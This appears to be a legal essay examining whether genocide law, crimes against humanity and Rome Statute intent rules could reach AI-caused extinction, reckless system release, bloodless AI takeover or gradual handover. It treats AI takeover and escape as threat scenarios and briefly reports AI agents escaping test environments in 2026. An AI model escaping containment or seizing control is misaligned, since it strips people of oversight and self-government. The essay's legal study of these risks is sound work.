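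On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), it ruled by nine votes to six against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports the Court's findings on the military operations of 2017: at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and attackers wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

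Few perpetrators announce a plan to destroy a group, so courts usually have to infer intent from their conduct. Under the Court's earlier case law, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the pattern of conduct, and the evidence must be "fully conclusive". Most earlier claims failed this test. In their cases against Serbia, Bosnia met it only for Srebrenica, and Croatia did not meet it.

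In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic concludes that the new judgment interprets genocidal intent as the Court did before, apart from some slight loosening. In the second part, he notes that one judge had invited the Court to reconsider the standard of proof, but the Court reaffirmed that evidence must be "fully conclusive".

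As Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, the court did clarify that genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference but need not be the perpetrator's only intent. An army may want to drive people out, punish them and destroy them as a group at the same time. The judges agreed on this principle but not on what the evidence showed. The six dissenters thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what Myanmar had done.

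The larger change may be in how the Court handles evidence. In 2015 it refused to examine the political and historical origins of the war in Croatia. Theilen's *Kontext Als Absicht* (2026) observes that it now considers the "general context", which in Myanmar's case included discriminatory laws and hate speech. Milanovic's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, reports the dissenters' complaint that the majority followed earlier judgments in form but treated the evidence, and to some extent the idea of destruction, more flexibly. Milanovic later wrote that the criticism was partly valid as a description, but that the majority's approach was legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) argues that the ruling makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Convention.

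The clarification about mixed intentions helps a little in prosecuting a plan to kill everyone. A defendant could not escape conviction for trying to destroy one people simply by showing that he also wanted everybody else dead. But the prosecution would still have to prove that he intended to destroy that people as such. A more flexible approach to evidence would make this intent easier to prove only if he had it.

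### The duty to prevent genocide

Under Article I of the Convention, states undertake to prevent genocide as well as to punish it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that someone will commit genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, within the limits of international law, to prevent the genocide so far as possible. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that makes a proper effort and fails has not breached it.

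How much a state must do to prevent genocide depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people who may commit it. In assessing this capacity, the Court considered geographical distance and the strength of political and other links. A state cannot excuse itself by showing that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serb forces and knew enough to see the danger at Srebrenica, but it did nothing to stop them. The Court nevertheless awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the massacre.

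The 2007 judgment also made the duty hard to enforce in time, since it held that a state could be responsible for a breach only if genocide had taken place. But the Court now apparently recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide, according to *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026). This fits Milanovic's view that the duty to prevent is the one matter on which the Court clearly departed from its earlier judgments. The Court can also issue urgent orders before it decides a case. In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2020), it ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, almost seven years before the final ruling.

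These rules would suit the dangers of AI quite well. A government that hosts a developer can inspect it, regulate it or shut it down, so the government has nearly the greatest possible capacity to influence events. It would also have to act on a serious risk without waiting for certainty, which matters when the harm might be irreversible.

But the risk has to be a risk of genocide. The Court said in 2007 that it was interpreting the duty to prevent in this Convention alone, not setting a general rule for every treaty with such a duty. Article IX gives the Court jurisdiction only over disputes about the Convention, so a state that sued under it over a looming takeover would have to show that the takeover threatened to destroy a protected group. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, have made reservations to Article IX, so neither can be sued under it without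 its consent.

### The four cases

Most prosecutions for deliberate destruction would concern plans that failed. People who used AI to design a pathogen meant to kill everyone could be guilty of attempted genocide or conspiracy to commit genocide only if they had the special intent to destroy a protected group. A plan that targeted one hated people first would probably show this intent, but a manifesto calling for the end of all human life, regardless of group, probably would not.

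A developer who recklessly releases a system wants nobody to die and so lacks the special intent required for genocide, however many people the system kills. Even if knowledge were enough, the developer might not be guilty, because they know only that the system may escape and kill. Other crimes may require less than intent. The developer could be guilty of aiding and abetting genocide if they supplied a system to a customer knowing that the customer meant to exterminate a people with it. Krstić's conviction for aiding and abetting rested on knowledge of that kind.

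A bloodless takeover need not involve any of the five acts. Some people might suffer distress at living under rulers they could not remove, but in *Croatia v. Serbia* the Court held that serious mental harm must be such as to contribute to the group's physical or biological destruction. The systems also provide good living conditions. If they prevented people from having children, they would be committing one of the five acts, and whether it was genocide would depend on whether someone, human or machine, had the required intent towards a protected group. If they only took over the upbringing of every child, a prosecutor would have to argue that machines are "another group", which the drafters almost certainly did not have in mind.

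Genocide is the crime that least fits a gradual handover of decisions to AI. In such a handover nobody attacks a group, and the officials and managers who delegate the decisions are usually trying to save money or govern better. Birth rates might fall as people came to prefer the company of machines, but the Genocide Convention covers a fall in births only when someone imposes measures to prevent them.

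## Crimes against humanity

When prosecutors cannot prove genocide, they often turn to crimes against humanity, as they did for most of the Khmer Rouge's victims. Any civilians can be victims of crimes against humanity, and the perpetrator need not intend to destroy a group. These crimes also include enslavement, apartheid and other ways of dominating people without killing them. The category therefore looks like a better basis for protecting humankind than the crime of genocide.

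Article 7 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute lists eleven kinds of act that can be crimes against humanity, from murder to apartheid. An act qualifies only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, the accused knows of the attack, and the attack follows from the policy of a state or organisation.

### What counts as an attack

According to the International Criminal Court's 2010 decision on Kenya, an "attack" in this legal sense must be a course of conduct in which people commit the acts listed in Article 7 many times, but it need not be military.

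At least for the International Criminal Court, this definition settles the disagreement between Luban and the Rwanda tribunal over whether mere pressure on a population can be an attack. Pressure counts only if it takes the form of listed acts. AI systems could therefore take control of every government in the world without launching an attack, as long as nobody committed a listed act such as killing, enslaving, imprisoning or persecuting people. (French legislators met a similar obstacle with human cloning, which is not an attack on civilians, and created a separate category for it in 2004.) However, an attack does not require any deaths, and enslaving many people would be enough.

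A widespread attack is large in scale, usually with many victims, and a systematic attack is organised. The prosecution has to prove only one of these, and anything done to all of humankind would be widespread.

Humankind probably also qualifies as a civilian population. In 2014 the judges who tried Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, treated the victims' nationality, ethnicity or other distinguishing features as irrelevant. The Kenya decision does describe the possible victims as groups distinguished by such features, but its judges were trying to exclude attacks on randomly selected individuals, and an attack on everyone would not be one. Some of the victims would be soldiers, but the population only has to be mainly civilian.

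The requirement that an attack be directed against civilians is harder to meet. Under the Kenya decision, civilians must be the primary object of the attack, not incidental victims. People who release a pathogen to kill everyone easily meet this requirement. A developer whose system escapes and kills millions does not, because the developer did not target anyone. The system itself may have targeted civilians, but a court would then have to decide whether software can direct an attack, a question the drafters of the Statute had no reason to consider.

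### Whether an AI company could be an "organisation"

The Statute does not define "organisation", and the judges in the Kenya case disagreed about what it means. Violence after Kenya's disputed presidential election in December 2007 killed more than 1,100 people. The prosecutor blamed much of it on networks of politicians, businesspeople and local leaders, and asked for permission to investigate.

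Two of the three judges agreed that a group's formal structure mattered less than whether it could carry out acts that infringe basic human values. They suggested looking at whether the group had a hierarchy, the means to mount an attack, control of territory, a criminal purpose or a stated intention to attack civilians, but treated none of these as essential.

Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented. According to the court's 2010 press release, he did not think that the crimes followed from the policy of a state or organisation. He reasoned that because the Statute mentions organisations alongside states, an organisation should have some of a state's characteristics. It should be a group that acts for a common purpose over a long time and has a hierarchy, a policy-making level, the power to punish its members, and the means to attack civilians on a large scale. Gangs and mobs would usually fail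 this test. In a 2011 dissent in one of the cases that followed, Kaul repeated that judges must draw a line between international crimes and those that national courts should try.

Hansen (2011) objects that a high threshold could exclude highly organised mass violence from the court's jurisdiction. Later judges have mostly sided with the majority. In the *Katanga* judgment, they required only enough structure to coordinate an attack. Kaul's view still has some practical importance. International Justice Monitor's *The dissent of Judge Kaul* (2011) points out that a dissent does not affect a decision's validity but indicates arguments the defence could use.

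An AI company would probably count as an organisation even under Kaul's definition. It lasts for years, has a board that makes policy, and can dismiss employees who disobey. Few companies have the means to attack a population, but one that had built a system capable of killing on a vast scale would. Such a company would fit Kaul's definition better than the Kenyan networks did. The defence could argue that a company is nothing like a state because it governs nobody, but Kaul did not include control of territory in his list of characteristics.

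A prosecutor would have much more trouble proving that the company had a policy to attack civilians. The Elements of Crimes, a document that states adopted to help judges apply the Statute, requires the state or organisation to actively promote or encourage the attack. Deliberate inaction can amount to a policy only in exceptional circumstances, when it is consciously aimed at encouraging an attack. Even then, judges may not infer the policy from inaction alone. A company that ignores its own safety team to release a product before its competitors has a policy of risking people's lives, which is different from a policy of attacking them.

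Such a company policy would not have to be in writing. The Kenya decision refers to an earlier Yugoslavia tribunal case in which the judges were willing to infer a plan from evidence such as speeches, propaganda, the mobilisation of forces and the scale of the violence. For an AI company, the equivalent evidence might be internal messages or employees' instructions to a system.

The policy requirement also excludes people who act alone. In 1996 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained that an individual who follows his own criminal plan, without encouragement from a government or group, does not commit a crime against humanity. In 2010 Matt Halling proposed that states remove the requirement. William Schabas replied in *Prosecuting Dr Strangelove, Goldfinger, and the Joker at the International Criminal Court* (2010) and asked how realistic Halling's scenarios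 were and why a court that can try only a few cases needs a wider mandate.

Schabas's argument was strong at the time, because hardly anyone could attack an entire population without an organisation. It becomes weaker if AI lets one person do what used to take an army or a large laboratory. International criminal law can also work without the requirement, which the Yugoslavia tribunal abandoned in 2002, followed by the Rwanda tribunal.

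The policy does not have to be the defendant's own, which could matter if people helped AI systems take power. A court that accepted a group of AI agents as an organisation could convict human collaborators who killed or imprisoned others to further the agents' plan. The majority's test in the Kenya case might allow this because it depends mainly on what a group can do, but Kaul's test would not because it requires a collection of persons.

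Finally, the accused must know of the attack. The Elements of Crimes for *Article 7 Crimes against humanity* do not require knowledge of every detail of the plan. If the attack is only emerging, it is enough that the accused intended to further it. An engineer who knowingly helped prepare a mass poisoning could be convicted even if she did not know when it would happen. She would lack the necessary knowledge if she believed that she was improving a chemistry assistant.

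### Whether human extinction would qualify

Alexander and Simon write that human extinction by AI "would likely qualify as a crime against humanity". Their main subject is whether AI systems could have rights and still have an off-switch, and they make this claim while arguing that states must protect people from AI. They support it only by citing Article 7 and do not go through the elements of the crime.

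If a state or organisation deliberately used AI to kill everyone, the obvious charge would be the crime against humanity of extermination. Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, extermination includes deliberately imposing conditions of life, such as cutting off food and medicine, that are calculated to destroy part of a population. The Elements of Crimes require the accused to have killed at least one person as part of a mass killing. Extermination does not require the special intent of genocide, so a defendant could not escape conviction by showing that he wanted to kill all human beings, regardless of group.

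But the international crime of extermination would mainly cover plots that had already killed a considerable number of people. The Statute punishes attempts, but if the police arrested the members of a doomsday organisation before they released their pathogen, nobody would yet have committed any of the listed acts, and a court might well decide that no attack took place. National prosecutors could still charge the members with conspiracy to murder or with terrorism offences.

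Recklessly releasing an AI system is not a crime against humanity under current law. The developer has no policy to attack civilians and does not target the victims. The crime also requires knowledge of an attack, and knowing that a system may escape is not enough. The number of deaths would not make up for any of these missing elements. The Rome Statute's general rules on fault also make it harder to prosecute reckless developers.

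The phrase "extinction by AI" could also describe a system that kills everyone on its own initiative. Alexander and Simon leave open whether AI could count as a "non-state actor", the legal term for armed groups and other private bodies. Even if it could, the court would still need a human defendant. So the claim holds for deliberate destruction by an organised group that has begun to kill, but probably not for any other kind of extinction. It does not cover a bloodless takeover or a gradual handover, since humankind survives both.

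### Domination without killing

Several of the acts in Article 7 consist of controlling or oppressing people. If life under a takeover fit the definition of one of these acts, committing it repeatedly could itself be the attack that the article requires, even if nobody was killed.

Enslavement is the most promising. The Statute defines it as exercising over a person one or more of the powers that an owner has over property. The leading case concerns Dragoljub Kunarac and Radomir Kovač, Bosnian Serb soldiers who held women and girls captive around the town of Foča in 1992 and 1993. They raped them and made them do housework, and Kovač sold some of them to other soldiers. In 2001 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted both men of enslavement. The judges held that buying or selling a person is not essential, and they listed other indications:

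- control of someone's movement and physical surroundings
- psychological control
- measures to prevent or deter escape
- force, threats or coercion
- the length of time involved
- a claim to exclusive control
- cruel treatment
- control of sexuality
- forced labour

Some of the indications of enslavement would be present after a takeover. The systems' power would be exclusive and might be permanent, and people would have nowhere to escape to. Good treatment would not be a defence, because cruelty is only one indication and people can be enslaved without it. Nor would it be a defence that people had welcomed the systems, since the appeal judges held in 2002 that the prosecution does not have to prove a lack of consent. To this extent, the law is consistent with Krook's view that people with a kind master still have a master.

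However, the people in a bloodless takeover may not be anyone's property. An owner can decide where a slave lives, what work she does and whom she sees. The only stated restrictions in the test case are that people cannot remove or overrule the systems, or change the terms of the arrangement. They might still choose their own homes, jobs and partners, as the subjects of an absolute monarch often could. Lawyers have not generally treated such subjects as slaves, and if political subjection were enough, every dictator would be guilty of enslavement.

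Whether a takeover is enslavement therefore depends on how closely the systems control individuals. If they assigned people to jobs, forbade them to leave and decided who could have children, a court could well call this slavery, provided it could attribute the control to a human defendant. If the systems controlled only laws, armies and public budgets, people would lose their collective autonomy but keep most of their individual autonomy, which is what the law of slavery protects. Similarly, Article 7 prohibits imprisonment and other severe deprivation of physical liberty, but people who cannot change their rulers still have physical liberty if they can go where they like.

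The definition of apartheid describes a takeover better than any other part of Article 7. It refers to an institutionalised regime of systematic oppression and domination, and an intention to maintain it. This is a lasting political order, whereas most of the other crimes concern what someone did to particular victims. The wording comes from South Africa's system of white minority rule, in which most South Africans had no say in how they were ruled.

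However, the regime must involve one racial group dominating another, and AI systems are not a race. The crime also requires inhumane acts similar in character to the others in Article 7, so white minority rule without such acts would not have been enough. People of one race who used AI to rule the others could be guilty. If the people in control came from every race and ruled everyone alike, this crime would not apply to them.

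Persecution is the severe and intentional deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity. The right to take part in government is arguably fundamental, and a deprivation can be severe without being violent. But persecution involves discrimination, and a takeover might treat all human beings the same. A prosecutor could argue that the systems discriminate between humans and machines, but being human is not yet a ground that Article 7 accepts. The accepted grounds are political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender grounds, and others that international law universally recognises as impermissible. The Statute also requires the persecution to be connected with another listed act or with another crime that the court can try.

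Persecution would be more useful against people who used AI to crush resistance to a takeover. Imprisoning those who campaigned for a return to human government would deprive them of fundamental rights on political grounds, and the imprisonment would supply the required connection to another crime. But a takeover that had no opponents, or could ignore them, need not involve such acts.

The last item in Article 7 is a residual clause covering "other inhumane acts" of a similar character that intentionally cause great suffering, or serious injury to the body or to mental or physical health. In 2021 judges used it to convict Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, of forced marriage, which the Statute does not mention. The clause is thus flexible enough to cover some losses of autonomy. But the people in a bloodless takeover are comfortable, unlike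 Ongwen's victims, who suffered terribly. Even if some felt humiliated or depressed, the prosecution would have to show that someone meant to cause this and that it amounted to great suffering or serious injury.

A gradual handover of control to machines fits none of these crimes. Voters who let an AI system set the budget do not own, persecute or imprison anyone. Even if people ended up in a condition that a court would call slavery, no state or organisation would have had a policy to put them there. Companies could still commit crimes during the handover, for example by using AI to run forced-labour camps, but those acts would be crimes whether or not humankind was losing control.

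### The treaty now being negotiated

States could change the definition in a text they are currently working on. Separate treaties cover genocide, torture and apartheid, but no treaty deals solely and comprehensively with crimes against humanity (Wetzel, *In Ergänzung zu Rom*, 2026). Academics began the project in 2008. The International Law Commission took it up in 2014 and finished a draft in 2019, but the draft made little progress at the UN over the next five years.

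The General Assembly ended the delay in December 2024 with resolution 79/122. Under the resolution, a conference to conclude the convention on crimes against humanity will meet in New York for three weeks in early 2028 and three more in 2029, according to the International Commission of Jurists. A preparatory committee held its first session from 19 to 30 January 2026. Support had seemed broad in October 2025, when Just Security counted only ten states in opposition among 127 statements. But less than five minutes into the January session, Russia challenged the election of Declan Smyth of Ireland as chair. The committee elected him after a long argument.

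Governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments. *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026), a survey of the submissions, counts 64 documents from 62 states and other entities. Nearly all the amendments to the definition would add acts to it. Five submissions concern forced marriage, several would add the slave trade, and Mexico wants to include starvation. Only China and Brazil would cut anything, both from the clause on other inhumane acts, which gives judges the most room to deal with new kinds of harm.

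Raman reports no proposal about AI or any other technology, although a survey of this length could miss a passing reference. A United Nations summary of an earlier debate records a suggestion that the treaty should reflect developments since the Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute, including "the potential impact of new technologies". But the suggestion concerned the preamble, which creates no crimes.

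Some of the proposals are nevertheless relevant to a loss of autonomy. Poland argues that forced marriage is wrong because it removes "relational autonomy", and that treating it only as sexual violence misses this. Governments rarely describe the harm of an international crime in terms of autonomy, though Poland means a person's control over her own relationships rather than a people's control over its government. Afghanistan, and separately Mexico, Iceland and Timor-Leste, would recognise gender apartheid. This would extend the idea of a criminal regime of domination beyond race, and states that accept one extension could consider another. Germany's definition of the slave trade includes acquiring or disposing of people with intent to reduce them to slavery, so it covers steps taken before anyone is enslaved. However, a developer who merely risked a takeover would not have that intent.

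More than 80 states spoke when the General Assembly's legal committee discussed the treaty on 12 and 13 October 2026, according to Wetzel. India asked for the treaty to cover terrorism, as IANS reported in *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026). Depending on the wording, this might cover a small group that attacked civilians with AI. The preparatory committee will meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027 to compile the draft and the proposed amendments into a single text, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Committee* page.

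The draft also contains a duty to prevent crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025) urges states to resist attempts to weaken this duty. It would require states to take effective legislative, administrative, judicial or other preventive measures in territory under their jurisdiction, and to cooperate with one another. The duty would be wider than the Genocide Convention's because it would cover a plan to kill people regardless of their group. It would not oblige a government to restrain a merely reckless developer, because the disaster the developer risks would not be a crime against humanity.

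Enforcement may be weak in any case. Raman points out that the convention would have no court of its own and would rely on states to prosecute. Only Portugal and the five Nordic countries drafted proposals for a body to monitor governments. Nine states led by Belgium want the International Court of Justice to hear disputes without allowing states to opt out, which Israel opposes. Raman concludes that governments find it easy to add crimes, because each addition gives their own prosecutors more power, but hard to accept outside supervision.

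That might make it easier to add an act such as permanently depriving a population of self-government. The deadline for the compiled text has passed, but governments can propose amendments at any time during the negotiations, according to the American Branch of the International Law Association. Because an attack consists of listed acts, adding this one would mean that a company or army that deliberately used AI to end self-government in one country after another would be carrying out an attack, even if it hurt nobody. The drafters would have to decide whether to cover ordinary coups and military occupations as well, and many governments would resist including them.

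The new act would still not cover reckless release or gradual handover, because the crime would still require an attack and a policy. In *The Draft Convention on Crimes Against Humanity*, Robinson (2014) expected any convention to keep the Rome Statute's definition despite legitimate concerns about the policy element, and the Commission kept it with only three changes. Few of the 2026 submissions challenge the draft's basic structure.

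## Who could be held responsible, and for what state of mind

Even if states added a new act to the list of crimes against humanity, a prosecutor would still have to identify a defendant and prove that defendant's state of mind. AI makes both tasks harder because hundreds of people may work on a system, and possibly none of them can predict what it will do.

### Why the law looks for a human being

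Some of the defendants at Nuremberg argued that international law applied only to states. The judges replied in 1946 that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and that punishing those men was the only way to enforce the law. Article 25 of the Rome Statute likewise limits the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction to natural persons. The statute's penalties are also written for human defendants. Article 77 provides for up to 30 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases, and allows fines and forfeiture only in addition to prison.

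Beaussonie's *La personnalité juridique en droit pénal* (2015) gives a more general reason. Civil liability exists to compensate, so it attaches to assets, and these can be somebody else's, as when an insurer pays for the damage a careless driver causes. Criminal responsibility exists to punish and attaches to a person's body and mind, so nobody else can take it over.

### The developer

A developer who deliberately uses an AI system to kill is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime alone, with others, or through another person, even one who is not criminally responsible, such as a small child sent to deliver a bomb. An AI system is not a person, so a court would probably treat it as a weapon and still hold its user responsible. The court's prosecutor takes a similar view of computers in general. In December 2025, the prosecutor's office issued a policy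 on cyber-enabled crimes that affirms that the Statute fully applies to conduct in cyberspace, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

A developer could also be an accomplice. Article 25 covers anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. This seems stricter than the law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which convicted Krstić of aiding genocide because he knew what others intended. An engineer who supplies a targeting system to a murderous army, and cares only about the fee, may know what the army will do but not have the purpose of facilitating its crimes. A prosecutor could then rely on another part of the article, which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Under that part, it is enough that the contributor knows the group intends to commit the crime.

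These rules on accomplices do not cover a developer who recklessly releases a system that kills on its own, because she is not assisting anyone else's crime. Whether she has committed a crime herself depends on her state of mind.

### The superior

Article 28 makes superiors responsible for crimes committed by people under their effective control if the superiors failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish those crimes. A military commander is then liable if he knew, or should have known, that his forces were committing crimes or were about to. A civilian superior, such as a chief executive, is liable only if she knew this or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" it.

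Consciously disregarding information is close to recklessness, so the article would work against an executive who ignores her safety team's warnings that employees plan to kill civilians with the company's system. If the system killed people on its own, the prosecutor would have to show that software can be a subordinate and can commit a crime. A court that accepted this would be extending the Statute by analogy, which Article 22 forbids.

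The requirement of effective control is also hard to apply when the accusation is that somebody lost control. A developer looks less like a system's superior the further the system has escaped from it. A prosecutor could answer that the failure happened earlier, when the developer could still have shut the system down, but there may have been no crime to prevent at that time.

Article 28 has been hard to apply even with human soldiers. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own army, sent troops to the Central African Republic in October 2002 to defend its president against an attempted coup. They killed, raped and looted. The International Criminal Court convicted Bemba as their commander in 2016, but its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered what a commander in another country could do. An executive whose system was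 running on stolen servers abroad would also argue that there was little they could do from another country.

### The company

International courts cannot try companies, although some national courts can. In 1998 France proposed giving the International Criminal Court this power, but the negotiators in Rome did not agree. French law makes companies liable for offences that their organs or representatives commit on their behalf, expressly including crimes against humanity, according to the translation in CJAD's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*. The penalties include fines, confiscation and, in some cases, dissolving the company.

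The leading case concerns the French cement company Lafarge, whose subsidiary paid armed groups, including the Islamic State, to keep a factory in northern Syria running during the civil war. Investigating judges charged Lafarge in 2018 with complicity in crimes against humanity. Opinio Juris' *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* (2022) explains that a Paris appeal court cancelled this charge in 2019 because Lafarge had paid to keep the factory open and had not intended to take part in the Islamic State's crimes.

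France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, disagreed. Its *Pourvoi n° 19-87.367* (2021) holds that a person is an accomplice if they know that others are committing or will commit a crime against humanity and make it easier for them. The accomplice need not belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan or approve of its crimes. The judges said this would not trivialise the crime, because the main perpetrators must still have acted under a concerted plan against a civilian population.

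In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. It imposed the maximum fine on the company and sentenced four former executives to between three and six years in prison, according to *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin that helped to bring the case. IHRB's *The Lafarge case* (2026) reports that, as of December 2026, everyone convicted had appealed and the separate investigation into crimes against humanity was still open.

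An AI company could face similar charges in France if it sold its systems to a government it knew to be exterminating people. It could not face them for recklessly releasing a system, because there would be no main perpetrator for it to assist and no concerted plan.

Critics usually object to convicting companies because shareholders bear the fine and managers treat it as a cost of doing business, and to convicting only managers because the company keeps its profits and hires replacements. The Lafarge court avoided both problems by convicting the company and its executives together. But it awarded no compensation to the more than 190 former employees who had joined the case, because it held that individuals cannot be victims of the crime of financing terrorism. The drafters of a crime against humankind would have to decide whether individuals could claim to be its victims.

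### The state and the machine

French law holds companies criminally liable but exempts the state, as Cahn and Iten point out. A state that prosecuted itself would be accuser, judge and defendant at once, and its citizens would pay any fine through their taxes. The International Law Commission included "international crimes" of states in a 1996 draft but dropped the idea in 2001. After a takeover, punishing a state would also punish the people who had just lost control of it.

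The remaining candidate is the machine. Swart (2023), in *Constructing "Electronic Liability" for International Crimes*, proposes giving AI systems legal personality and holding them liable for the crimes they carry out. She argues that courts will often be unable to identify a human behind the machine, and that the law already treats companies as persons. She accepts that AI systems have no guilty mind, so she would hold them liable without fault, which is called strict liability. That would require a new treaty. The International Criminal Court's judges have held that its Statute does not permit strict liability.

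A milder version has had some political support. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots could be made to pay for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea.

Beaussonie's account of criminal responsibility suggests why electronic personhood would achieve little in criminal law. An AI system has no body to imprison and, on Swart's own view, no guilt to punish. A court could order somebody to delete the system, but a government can do that to a dangerous product without a conviction. It would also be unclear which of a thousand identical copies to punish. To pay a fine, the system would need money from somebody, and developers might gladly fund a defendant that took the blame for them.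 Legal personality also usually brings rights, such as the right to own property, which could help AI systems accumulate the power the law was trying to keep from them.

Swart is right that some harms may have no guilty human behind them, but that does not mean a court should find a machine guilty. If the law's requirements for the developer's state of mind are too demanding, states could change them directly.

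### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is criminally responsible only if she acts with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may regret the deaths, but he knows that the passengers will die, so the law treats him as intending to kill them.

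Judges at the International Criminal Court at first disagreed about how sure a person must be that a result will follow from her conduct. In 2007 the judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted *dolus eventualis* as sufficient. This is a form of fault from continental law in which a person sees that a result may follow and accepts that it may. It is similar, but not identical, to recklessness in common law.

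Two years later, another group of judges rejected this reading when they decided which charges against Bemba should go to trial. The International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) rests mainly on the words "will occur". The judges reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include mere risks. They concluded that a defendant who does not want the result must regard it as a "virtual certainty", something that will follow unless an unexpected event prevents it. They also noted that a 1996 draft had defined recklessness, for use with any crime that expressly allowed it, but that the negotiators deleted the definition in Rome.

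The prosecutor had charged Bemba with committing the crimes jointly with the president he was helping, and pointed to what his soldiers had done on earlier missions. The judges did not accept that this showed he knew these crimes were virtually certain, and sent him to trial only as a commander. Evidence that an AI company's earlier systems had misbehaved would probably fail in the same way, because it would show that the company knew of a danger, but not that it was almost sure of a disaster.

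*Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) reports that the court has since followed the *Bemba* reading and that most commentators agree with it, though some still argue that Article 30 covers certain kinds of conscious risk-taking. Greipl also explains that the standard is hard to apply to AI because a system that learns from data can behave in ways its own programmers did not foresee, and even experts may be unable to say why. The less predictable a system is, the harder it is to prove that anyone was virtually certain of what it would do, so a developer who does not understand her system could have a better defence than one who does.

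Predictability matters less if the defendant wants the harm. Most scholars think that a person who means to cause a result intends it even if she considers success unlikely, just as someone with poor aim can be guilty of attempted murder. Greipl reports a minority view that Article 30 still requires her to be aware that the result is nearly certain, because it demands both intent and knowledge. On that view, someone who released a pathogen hoping to kill everyone, but who thought success unlikely, might escape conviction. That strange result is a good reason to prefer the majority's reading.

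### A 10% chance of killing everyone

Suppose that a developer believes there is a 10% chance that her new system will kill everyone, and a 90% chance that it will harm nobody. She does not want anyone to die. She releases it anyway. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the expected number of deaths is:

0.10 × 8.2 billion = 820 million

This is roughly ten times the number of people who died in the Second World War. But leaving aside the other elements of any crime, the developer does not meet the requirements of Article 30. She does not mean to kill, and she is not aware that deaths *will* occur, because she thinks it nine times as likely that they won't. The 820 million is an average over the possible outcomes, not the number of deaths in any one of them.

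A second developer is practically certain that switching on her system will electrocute one technician, but expects no other harm. She has the intent that Article 30 requires for that death. Intent under the article depends on how certain a result is, regardless of its scale, so the second developer counts as an intentional killer and the first as someone who took a risk.

The gap widens if several developers take the same gamble. If 44 developers each released a system with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, humankind's chance of surviving all 44 would be 0.9^44, or about 1%. Extinction would be close to a virtual certainty, yet no developer would have been anywhere near certain of causing it.

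A recklessness standard would lead to a different result. A court would ask whether the developer knew of the risk and whether she had a good enough reason to take it. She plainly knew, since she had put a number on it. Other developers could hardly claim they had never thought of the danger, now that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026. The worse the possible harm, the better the developer's reason would have to be. Firing a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers at a stranger's head is reckless even though the stranger will probably live, and the developer is imposing that kind of risk on everyone.

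The developer might answer that the system could cure diseases and save many lives. Surgeons take 10% risks with patients' lives and are not criminals, but they normally have the patient's consent and operate because the patient would otherwise be likely to die or suffer badly. Humankind had not consented to the developer's risk, and most people were not about to die. The most serious argument she might make is that a less careful competitor would have released a similar system the next month. This might persuade a court if it were true and her release made the competitor's less dangerous, but merely wanting to be first would not justify the release.

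Under *dolus eventualis*, the outcome would depend more on the developer's attitude. The *Bemba* decision quotes the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment in the case of Milomir Stakić, under which even conduct of "minimal risk" can be intentional killing if the person shows manifest indifference to human life. A 10% risk would therefore be high enough. The developer could be guilty if she had written that the possible deaths were acceptable, but probably not if she had sincerely trusted that her safety measures would work.

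National laws already contain rules that depend on the size of a danger. Under France's *Code pénal article 121-3* (2017), a person who only indirectly caused harm can be criminally responsible if she exposed others to a particularly grave risk that she could not have been unaware of. This rule fits the developer well, but legislators wrote it with accidents such as falling scaffolding in mind, not human extinction. The resulting offence is involuntary homicide, for which the maximum sentence in France is five years, even if the person deliberately broke a safety rule.

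### Reasons to keep the strict standard

There are good arguments for keeping Article 30 despite this example. The judges in the *Bemba* decision wanted to apply the law as it was, not as they might wish it to be in order to reach more defendants. The *Lafarge* judges described crimes against humanity as the gravest crimes, which target humanity itself and deny it. Those words would lose some of their force if a court also used them for a person who wanted nobody to die.

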